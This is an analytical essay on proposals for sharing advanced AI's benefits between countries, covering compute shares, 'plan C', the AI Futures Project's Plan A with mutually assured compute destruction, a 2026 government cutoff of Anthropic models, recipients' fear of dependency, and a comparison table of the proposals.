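Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on the All-In podcast in 2024 that everyone might get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate to cancer research. The right to sell would make a slice valuable even to someone with no use for AI. It would also let a government buy or seize its citizens' slices. China has about 17% of the world's people, so if it collected all of their slices, it would control the same share of the computing power given away. If the chips stayed in the provider's data centres and ran only approved models,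 the slices would probably leak about as much as an ordinary subscription.

Other people in the AI industry want responsible companies to win first and share later. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises one such strategy, the "plan C" that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep possible. Under this plan, the AI companies that care most about safety would build the largest lead they can. Just before AI became truly dangerous, they would pause, use their lead to make one model safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful competitors caught up. The best argument for this is that those competitors won't stop, so a lead may be the only way to get time for safety work.

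Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies with an idea from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander had praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks plan C betrays this ideal, because a Chinese company convinced of its own good intentions could adopt the same plan, and then both companies would be racing. He claims only medium confidence, and Alexander could answer that the race is happening anyway. But plan C also relies on a promise that the company would keep only after it had won. Outsiders would get nothing until the company chose to release its model, and they could do little if it changed its mind.

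### Keeping the peace without a leader

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which nobody wins the race. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. People's own conversations with AI models would stay private.

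All the know-how therefore leaks, by design. As in Stafford and Trager's model, sharing knowledge keeps the other side able to resume the race. The leader also gives up the lead that made its promises hard to trust, but each country still has to trust the other not to cheat.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains how it would deter cheating. He estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. Each country would declare these and let the other inspect them. A secret project would have only the remaining computing power, so it should progress more slowly than the public ones.

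Each country would also give its rival the means to destroy its new data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. In case somebody found a way round the codes, the United States would build its new data centres in a place like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a place like Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's new data centres, though Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips first. Both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal, and neither would have had to bomb the other's territory.

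A host country might also benefit. Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia, which has no AI industry, could ask to own some of the data centres and to see what happens inside them. It could reasonably ask for a lot, because a foreign army might one day try to seize the data centres it hosts.

The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo cites about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same.

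Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* supports the plan's basic logic but warns that the plan would make a failure much more dangerous, because chips keep accumulating while software progress pauses. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033, taking about two weeks, and would take about 14 hours in 2040. If one side cheated, the other might not detect it and agree on a response in time.

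Forethought's main doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds its fire because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect the country that cheated. If the United States started racing, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

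Retaliating would even leave China further behind the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. After mutual destruction, only the chips that countries had kept in storage would remain, and the US stockpile would have ten times the computing power of China's. Forethought considers having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would solve the problem of hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin both countries.

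If China didn't retaliate, it would still enter the new race far stronger than it is today, with more chips and full knowledge of American methods. An American official might call this the largest possible leak. Forethought would rather begin by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, because a country can add chips later but will be very reluctant to scrap valuable ones.

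Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement debated whether publishing research is wise. One feared that somebody would publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make control of large data centres useless. This reader wanted to limit such knowledge to vetted scientists, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret.

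### A service that stopped overnight

Most countries have no leading AI company and couldn't bargain as Mongolia might. They would probably receive AI as a service, which can end quickly, as they saw in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone on 12 June instead of trying to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality.

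The government cited national security. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* describes a dispute over a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Anthropic considered trivial. *Fable's return and fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. Subscribers had regained access to Fable 5 by July.

Anthropic had sold this service commercially, and nobody had promised it to other countries as a share of AI's benefits. The case is still relevant to such promises because a government that feared misuse of the models ended up cutting off its closest allies along with everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the cutoff a "wake-up call" and described access to such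 models as critical infrastructure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya drew the same lesson for British companies. Fable 5 returned quickly, but a hospital that had rebuilt its work around the model would still have faced a few weeks of disruption.

### What recipients fear

Poorer countries have more reason to worry because they have less to retaliate with. Dennis and colleagues cite Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born researcher, among those who argue that concentrating AI in rich countries could make poor ones technologically dependent. They define technological self-determination as a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its people's values and needs, without undue outside influence. A country that runs its schools and tax office on a foreign model gives up some of that ability, even if the model works perfectly.

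Dennis and colleagues also describe how sharing could become coercive. A leader could threaten to withdraw AI that a country had come to depend on. It could also restrict trade in something the country would otherwise have bought freely, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The country would be told it was receiving a benefit, but would be worse off than before the restriction.

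Policy advice in Washington partly supports these fears. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for large computing centres of their own. These applications might do a lot of good, but a government that wants its own AI industry would notice that they are partly intended to weaken that desire.

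In Tech Policy Press, Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij write that governments outside the rich world want control over AI and sovereignty over their own AI economies, and that "sharing" can amount to dependency. They compare AI with global health, where poorer countries have provided genetic material for research but usually not received a fair share of the resulting products.

In 2007 Indonesia's government stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. Other governments have also been wary of gifts meant to be safe for the giver, such as the weather computer offered to India and the nuclear fuel bank.

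### Why a recipient might refuse a safe gift

The recipient's main worry is that the leader can monitor a service and switch it off. Measures that make sharing safer for the leader can therefore make it riskier for the recipient.

A simple calculation shows when a country should refuse. Let $b$ be the value of the service while it lasts, $q$ the chance that the leader withdraws it, and $d$ the damage if it stops after the country has come to depend on it. Let $a$ be the value of the best alternative that the country could control by itself, such as an older model on its own computers. It should accept the service only if

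$$(1-q)\,b - q\,d > a$$

Suppose $b$ is 10, $d$ is 40 and $a$ is 4. The country should refuse if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 12%, even though the service is two and a half times as good as the alternative. A country with no alternative, so that $a$ is 0, should accept a risk of up to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the difference could explain why the poorest countries may accept a service that France or India turns down. Europe built its own rocket partly because of this kind of risk.

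The damage $d$ comes largely from what a country stops doing while it relies on the leader. If its engineers emigrate and its own projects close, it can't simply go back to where it was. Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise could leave recipients more vulnerable than no promise would. The leader might also impose conditions that raise $d$ and lower $a$, such as requiring a country to use only the leader's cloud services or to give up developing competing models.

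Safety rules can also cause lasting resentment. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's limits for security, but Dennis and colleagues note that the inequality between them and the nuclear powers has become more contentious. An agreement that let a few states keep building frontier AI while the rest received medicines would probably provoke the same complaint.

### How a leader could answer these objections

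One proposal is to start by sharing things that stay useful even if the leader loses interest. Dennis and colleagues favour digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and a fibre-optic cable keeps working after relations with the leader worsen. A cable adds a little to the recipient's power to challenge the leader, since an army can use it too, but far less than a shipment of AI chips would.

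Publishing the weights of older models would also help, because no government can withdraw them once they are published. A country could use the leader's newest model as a service and keep an older one ready on its own computers. This lowers $d$ and raises $a$, if the country has the chips and engineers to run the older model.

Other answers give recipients a say in the terms. O'Keefe wants the states that would receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share. Dennis and colleagues suggest treating a share in governance as a benefit in its own right. They cite a UN report on seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN, which found that 118 countries were part of none of them, while the G7 countries were part of all seven. A vote wouldn't force a dominant leader to deliver the benefits, but it could at least keep the worst conditions out of the agreement.

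Recipients may do better by using leverage they already have. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote in 2025, could demand both access to the best models and help building its own. Smaller countries could bargain as a group. Indonesia's refusal to send virus samples eventually led to a 2011 WHO agreement under which companies that receive such samples promise vaccines or other help in return. Rivalry between the leading AI countries also helps recipients. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to have to compete with Chinese offers of technology that come with fewer conditions, and it is harder for the United States to bully a country that can turn to China.

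### The proposals side by side

The leakage ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence on each kind of benefit. Most of the proposals contain little about what would make the leader deliver the benefits, so much of the last column is inference.

| Proposal | What it would share | Expected leakage | What would hold the leader to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's deal | "Peaceful benefits", mostly undefined | Low for medicines, high for data centres | Very little once the leader has won |
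| Amodei's coalition | Chips among members; economic and medical benefits more widely | Almost total between members; low to adversaries if export controls work | Allies' control of parts of the chip supply chain; little for poorer members |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Model access, reserved computing power, training, cash | Low to moderate | Agreed procedures, and the leader's need for help with export controls |
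| Zuckerberg's plan | A free service, with extra computing power by auction | Moderate, through distillation and direct use | Meta's commercial interests and competition |
| Microsoft's open letter | Model weights | High for new models, low for ones that rivals can already match | Nothing for future models; nobody can take back published ones |
| Altman's compute shares | A slice of computing power for each person | Moderate, or high if governments collect the slices | Not specified |
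| Alexander's plan C | A safe model, once the leading companies have built it | Almost none before release | The companies' goodwill, and competitors catching up |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | All AI research, with frontier AI in many countries | Total, by design | Each side's power to destroy the other's new data centres, if it would use it |
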